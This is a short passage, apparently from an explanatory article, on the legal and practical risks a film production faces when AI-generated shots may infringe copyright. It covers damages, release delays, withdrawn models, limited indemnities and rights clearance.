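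The law limits statutory damages to $150,000 for each work copied, however many shots are involved. The owner can instead claim actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. For a wide release, the worst outcome may be a court order that delays the film. Missing the weekend of the country's 250th anniversary would have cost *Young Washington* far more than replacing one landscape, which might cost a few thousand dollars.

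A ruling against a developer could also hurt a production that had copied nothing. The developer might withdraw the model during post-production, and the artists would have to use a different one to make the remaining shots match. Some AI companies promise to cover their customers' legal costs, but these promises usually have limits and may not apply if the customer ignored the rules. Distributors and insurers usually want producers to confirm that they have the rights to everything in the film, which is hard to do if they can't say which model made a shot.
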